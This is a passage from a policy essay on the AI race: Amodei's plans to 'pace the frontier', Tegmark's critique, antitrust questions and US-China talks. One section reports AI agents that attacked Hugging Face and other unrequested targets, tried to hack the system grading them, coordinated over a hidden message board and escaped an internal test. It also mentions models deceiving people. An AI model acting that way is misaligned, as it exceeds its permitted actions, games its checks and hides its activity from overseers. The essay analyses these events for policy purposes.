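But the builders of the car did not believe it might end civilization, whereas Amodei thinks AI could, and people who never use Claude would share the danger. A legislature's silence is a weak form of consent when its members know much less than the companies about what is coming. Lovely's argument applies equally to Altman, who has said that a 10% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable. It also makes the word "democratic" less convincing in both men's plans, because an elected government can take part in a race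 that its voters never chose to enter.

### Must a careful company stay at the front?

Defenders of both companies usually start by separating an argument from the motives of the person making it. China is short of chips whether or not Anthropic profits from the shortage, and anyone can check the production figures. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take the company's word. For example, only Anthropic's staff can see how much its unreleased models speed up its research, and Amodei relies on that evidence when he warns that a lead may become impossible to catch. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but not to assume the claim is false.

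Anthropic also defends its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. In its view, quitting would not stop the technology, and the company would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models, influence laws and set an example.

But every leading company can say this. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop such a powerful technology alone. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, reportedly over its direction and safety culture, and started Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 after criticizing OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but their distrust of one another produced more competitors and a faster race.

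The leading companies cannot all be right that they are more careful than the rest, and outside observers disagree about which ones are. Hoffman counts OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, along with Anthropic, among the companies trying to develop AI safely. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but Altman is not.

The reply holds only if the careful company's presence does not intensify the race enough to outweigh the benefit of its caution. In an invented example, four companies are equally likely to build powerful AI first. The careful one has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and each of the others has a 10% chance. The overall risk is 8.75%. If the careful company quits, the risk rises to 10%, so it should stay. But suppose the added competition from the careful company makes every company cut corners, raising all their risks by a fifth. The overall risk with it in the race is then 10.5%,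 and it would do better to quit.

A company has to show that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it, and that it doesn't make the others more reckless. Anthropic has some evidence on the first point relative to Chinese developers, few of which had published safety tests by 2025. It has much less on the second. Its products have pushed OpenAI and Google to compete harder, and its safety practices may have pushed them to be more careful, but nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

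Even if the reply succeeds, it only justifies staying in the race while the others do. In the example, a law that cut every company's risk to 5% would be better than either choice open to the careful company. If a company stays only because its rivals would otherwise take over, it should welcome a strict rule that binds them all. Whether Altman and Amodei support such rules is a fairer test of them than whether they will quit. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts in its favor, though the law is mild. OpenAI did badly on this test in 2025, when it sought protection from state laws, and better in 2026, when Altman supported giving the government power to slow every company down.

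Passing the test would not make either man accountable. Even if Amodei is sincere and right about China, eleven people still have most of the formal control over his company. Outsiders can judge his arguments, but they cannot remove him if his judgment gets worse, or remove a less scrupulous successor. The same problem applies to Altman, whether or not he is sincere.

### Keeping a national lead from becoming a corporate one

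For a democracy to hold the lead, its public institutions would first have to know what the companies have. Inspectors would need to see the most capable models inside the companies, including those not yet on sale, and learn who could use them and for what. Otherwise a few executives could use a model much better than anyone else's to influence politics or markets before the public knew it existed. Karpf doubts that evaluators invited by the companies can do this, because the companies can ignore them or hire them away if they have no legal backing. A public body would have to pay the inspectors, and a law would have to guarantee their access.

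The government would also need a lawful way to stop a company. The June order showed that it already has a crude one, but that order came from the executive branch alone, on technical grounds that many experts rejected. If presidents can switch off any company's model whenever they like, the concentrated power merely moves from the companies to the president. A better law would set out in advance what justifies such an order and let a court review any order within days.

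Competition would need protection too. A government that depends on one supplier cannot credibly threaten to stop buying from it, and citizens who can choose among several models are harder to manipulate. Regulators could limit how much of one frontier company another may own, starting with Google's share of Anthropic. They could also make the companies pay for the harm they cause. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already be much more aggressive about this.

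A government has its best opportunity to set conditions on the leading companies when it offers them public money. In return for loan guarantees or power for data centers, legislators can demand inspections, a share of the profits, or computing time for universities and smaller companies. They would have to ask before the data centers are finished, because afterward the companies would have much less reason to agree.

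## Whether seeking a lead allows caution or prevents it

Inspections, court review and safety tests take time, which companies in a race can rarely spare. Amodei argues that a lead over China would provide that time. Critics reply that countries use it up trying to get the lead. Who is right depends on Amodei's first premise, that the development of powerful AI will not stop, and on whether that development can still slow down.

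### A race that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy in October 2024, the month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he contrasted an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Tegmark expected that if democracies tried to pull ahead, China would race too, both would cut corners on safety, and the first to build AI as capable as people would lose control of it. He predicted an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, rather than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

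His argument depends on people learning to build such AI before they learn to control it, which he thought very likely. Companies mostly trained models not to say harmful things, and he compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also didn't believe any company that claimed to have a secret plan for controlling its AI. Such a company might lose the race, and would then be far better off if the winner could control its AI, so it had every reason to publish the plan.

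An example with invented numbers shows when a country should drop out of such a race. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and loss of control is worth −100 to both countries. An even race has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control, so each country's expected result is −30. If one drops out, the other can take more care, and the risk falls to 10%. The country that dropped out then has an expected result of −19, so it was right to quit even though the other continued. If the risk falls only to 25%, its expected result is −32.5, and it should have kept racing. It should also keep racing if it believes defeat would be worth −80, because defeat is then nearly as bad as loss of control.

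One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the main disagreement was over whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, which Amodei greatly fears. Another disagreed with Tegmark's claim that the only winning move is not to play, and said the winning move is an agreement, since neither country loses anything if both stop.

Tegmark proposed that countries start without a treaty. Each would encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that does specific jobs, and set safety standards for it like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy human-level AI until they had shown that the risk was below a set number, just as nuclear reactor operators must show that the yearly chance of a meltdown is below one in a million. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development too. The United States and China would each do this out of self-interest,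 then align their rules and press other countries to follow.

Self-interest is a less reliable check on governments with AI than with drugs. A government that approves a bad drug harms its own patients and gains nothing, but one that approves risky AI might gain a military advantage. Tegmark answers that no army wants a weapon it can't control. That would restrain a government that knew its AI was uncontrollable, but not one that wrongly thought its AI was safe.

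### How much time a lead buys

In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted much of this reasoning about evenly matched rivals. He said that if the United States and China were level at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing forward. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if the United States alone slowed down. His solution was to get further ahead, since a country with a two-year lead could perhaps spend six months of it making its AI safe.

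Suppose a country stops improving its AI for 12 months while its rival continues at the usual speed. If it starts with an 18-month lead, it still has a lead of 6 months at the end. If it starts with a 3-month lead, the rival ends up 9 months ahead. Slowing to half speed costs half as much:

| Lead at the start | After a 12-month halt | After 12 months at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
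| 7 months | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |

Eighteen months is the middle of the range Anthropic wants for the American lead by 2028, but Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months. Amodei's reply therefore works much better for the lead he hopes for than for the current one.

How a country gets its lead also matters. If it gains six months by skipping safety tests and then spends six months on the tests, the lead is gone. Amodei recognized this problem, which is why he favors export controls. Going faster leaves less time for care, but denying chips to China lengthens the lead without any American company having to hurry. This is his best answer to Tegmark. He admitted that the plan might prove futile and that the United States would also have to speed up somewhat.

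A leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead by slowing down. American companies led from 2023 to 2025, but they were racing one another and did not slow down.

### Companies that are level with each other

Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China and has three equally advanced frontier companies. If one stops for a year to study its models, the country keeps its whole lead because the other two carry on. But the careful company is now a year behind them and has lost customers and staff, and powerful AI arrives no later. The country can use some of its 18 months for safety only if all three companies slow down together.

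Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law could bind all three. He added that even without a law, a company that behaved well would make careless rivals look bad and give regulators a reason to pursue them.

By the summer of 2026, many people in frontier AI companies wanted a joint slowdown. Almost 1,400 of their employees had signed a petition by mid-September, after it began in July. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers warned that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They did not specify how governments should pace development.

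OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Each had disclosed that its internal models had hacked outside websites. Each paused some training, then largely resumed it after strengthening its safeguards. Neither company adopted a formal pause, although OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

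*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) explains what a joint slowdown would require. The companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as a model's abilities, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources for new systems. Then someone would have to check that every company complied. The methods for checking are new, and nobody knows yet which are technically possible. Finally, the government would have to permit the agreement and make it binding, because a single company that continued at full speed could create almost as much risk as before.

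### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI progress had recently accelerated and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei describes these agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading it. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had been able to use a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, so he did not treat this as OpenAI's problem alone.

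In early 2025, Amodei had asked supporters of a pause for evidence, and the incident provided some of it. It was enough for him to favor slowing AI development but not stopping it. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how such behavior arises and how to prevent it. He believed an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk.

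The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
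3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

As Bauschard reports, Amodei's essay says he thinks that until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Bessent, who had rejected any pause, that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. He argued that the Chinese projects would run the risks American companies were avoiding, and that if those projects succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily. He also repeated his call for tighter controls on chips and distillation.

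Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own rule a country with a lead of about seven months can slow down by only about seven months. The rest of that time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead, but probably not within the 6 to 12 months in which he expects a swarm to become so dangerous. The agreement, his third step, is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

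### A speed limit in law

In Part 2 of the essay, published on November 30, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the model, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. The government could block a model's training or use, including internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

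The speed limit is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Researchers would keep using the previous model while they and the evaluators studied the new one. The wait would interrupt recursive self-improvement at the point where each model would start speeding up work on the next.

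Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate what this would achieve, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The middle estimates, from a wide range, are that it would delay AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If these estimates are about right, the United States could adopt the law without losing a seven-month lead, but would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants.

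Anthropic also took two voluntary steps, which show how little a company gives up by slowing down alone. It will try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also delayed a training run by six weeks. Research continued in the meantime, so this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, which he thinks slightly underestimates the effect.

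Amodei says he does not simply let competitors go first because Anthropic's strategy works best from the front. In this "race to the top", a careful company attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy its safety practices. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

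Mowshowitz reports that Amodei is more relaxed about China in the second essay than in the first. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. He backs three bills that would tighten the chip controls.

### Joint restraint as joint power

Altman replied to the first essay within hours. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and calling this a main subject of OpenAI's recent discussions. Elon Musk also responded favorably, so the leaders of three competing companies had publicly agreed that their products should improve more slowly.

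Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies reached an agreement, because executives can share an opinion without making a deal. The law also lets competitors jointly ask the government for regulation, so the companies could lobby together for Amodei's waiting period, but they might break the law if they privately adopted one together.

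If four companies privately agreed to release better models only once a year, customers would pay the same for slower progress, and the companies might save billions on training. They might also set standards that a new competitor could not meet. A few executives would decide how quickly everyone else got better medicine or stronger cyberweapons. The agreement might make the world safer, but it would concentrate power over the public, because nobody outside the companies could change its terms. Karpf raised this problem when he asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

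A law could require the same waiting period without giving the companies that power, since voters can replace the legislators who wrote it. But Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time, and Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. Some people think a president could also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Amodei's second step therefore depends on the government, which did not want it when he proposed it.

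### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials took Amodei's first essay as an attack. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling it further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", which treats one executive's essay almost as American policy. The state newspaper Global Times quoted the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing while restricting its access to chips and trying to widen the American lead.

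Two days later the newspaper argued in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were not really in conflict. The telecoms expert Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. The trade researcher Zhou Mi thought Americans assumed that other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat those countries.

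Xiang's complaint has some merit, even though a state newspaper chooses experts who support the government and China has an interest in getting more chips. Under Amodei's plan, China would accept limits on its AI, allow others to verify them, and still be unable to buy the chips it needs to catch up. Chinese leaders might accept this if they were worried enough about losing control of AI, or if the limits held back American companies more than Chinese ones.

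Some Western critics worry about Amodei's language. Shultz accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, writes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (The Straits Times, 2026) that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He suggests emphasizing what both countries could lose, as in Cold War arms control talks.

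Harsh language does not always prevent agreements. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about export controls. Those controls probably matter more to Beijing than Amodei's harsh language, though the language makes it easier for officials to dismiss the plan.

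### Could the United States slow down alone?

If the United States could slow down without falling behind, it would not have to wait for China. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that this might be possible because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It notes that some people who warn of China overtaking the United States also accuse Chinese companies of copying. If those companies depend on copying, Chinese progress should slow when American progress does.

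Whether a lead allows caution depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models. Suppose the United States halts for 12 months with a lead of seven months. If China would otherwise get half its progress from new American models, it advances by only six months and stays a month behind. If it gets none that way, it ends up five months ahead. Even in the first case, China might advance by more than six months, because its companies could keep learning from models that were already public until they had nearly caught up. The essay presents this argument as speculative and suggests measuring the share of China's progress that comes from American models.

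The essay also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases more than internal progress, which would protect the lead. But this would do little to reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test.

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The company's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two companies have equally good AI. If the United States used its entire seven-month lead for safety work, a company with that advantage could rebuild the lead in about eight months.

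Parrack also argues that going at full speed wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise steal much of the American lead overnight. And if both countries' AI remained equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as much of it.

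The weakness in this argument is that American companies have had far more computing power for years and are still only months ahead. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, which is plausible but unproven. China might also pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack's case is stronger for a modest slowdown, which the United States could reverse if China began to catch up, than for one that used up the entire lead.

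### What China and the United States have agreed

The AI dialogue and the incident hotline came out of Trump and Xi's summit in Washington in late September. Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down, limit a model or admit inspectors.

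Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, proposed five outcomes for the AI talks. The governments would set up an emergency channel, define a "genuine security threat" from AI, create a working group on pacing, publish research on controlling AI, and have their presidents jointly declare their concern about loss of control. The summit produced the channel and another round of talks. The announced terms do not define a threat, and the two countries would need a definition before they could agree on when to slow down.

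There are signs that Beijing might want more. The Center argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to fear uncontrolled AI, because nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Party may fear an accident at an American company more than one at home. Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, and he took AI's risks more seriously than Trump did at the summit, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In a post before the talks, Chinese state television set two conditions for discussing rules. The countries should separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and the United States should apply the rules to its own companies, with outside audits. Amodei's embedded evaluators and mandatory tests would largely meet the second condition.

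Singer thinks China's rejection of pacing probably reflects its rivalry with the United States and could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. On the American side, a Chinese offer would remove Bessent's stated objection to a pause.

Lifland would not wait for that offer. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland accepts that the United States cannot stay paused while China continues, but he would use the existing lead to test whether China would continue.

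A failed test would be a serious setback, because with a lead of seven months, every month of a pause that rivals didn't match would use up a seventh of it. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a Chinese company had secretly continued.

Events in 2026 support Amodei's premise that AI development will not stop, since companies resumed training after serious incidents and neither government has agreed to halt. They give less reason to think governments cannot slow it. Trump's administration opposed a pause, but it took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center says the administration also runs what amounts to a secret licensing system for American frontier models, while exempting Chinese open models.

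A government that already delays American models could adopt Amodei's waiting period and offer to lengthen it if China did the same. Lifland estimates that the first 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The United States would risk much less on China's response than it would with a complete pause, and it would still be ahead if China refused.
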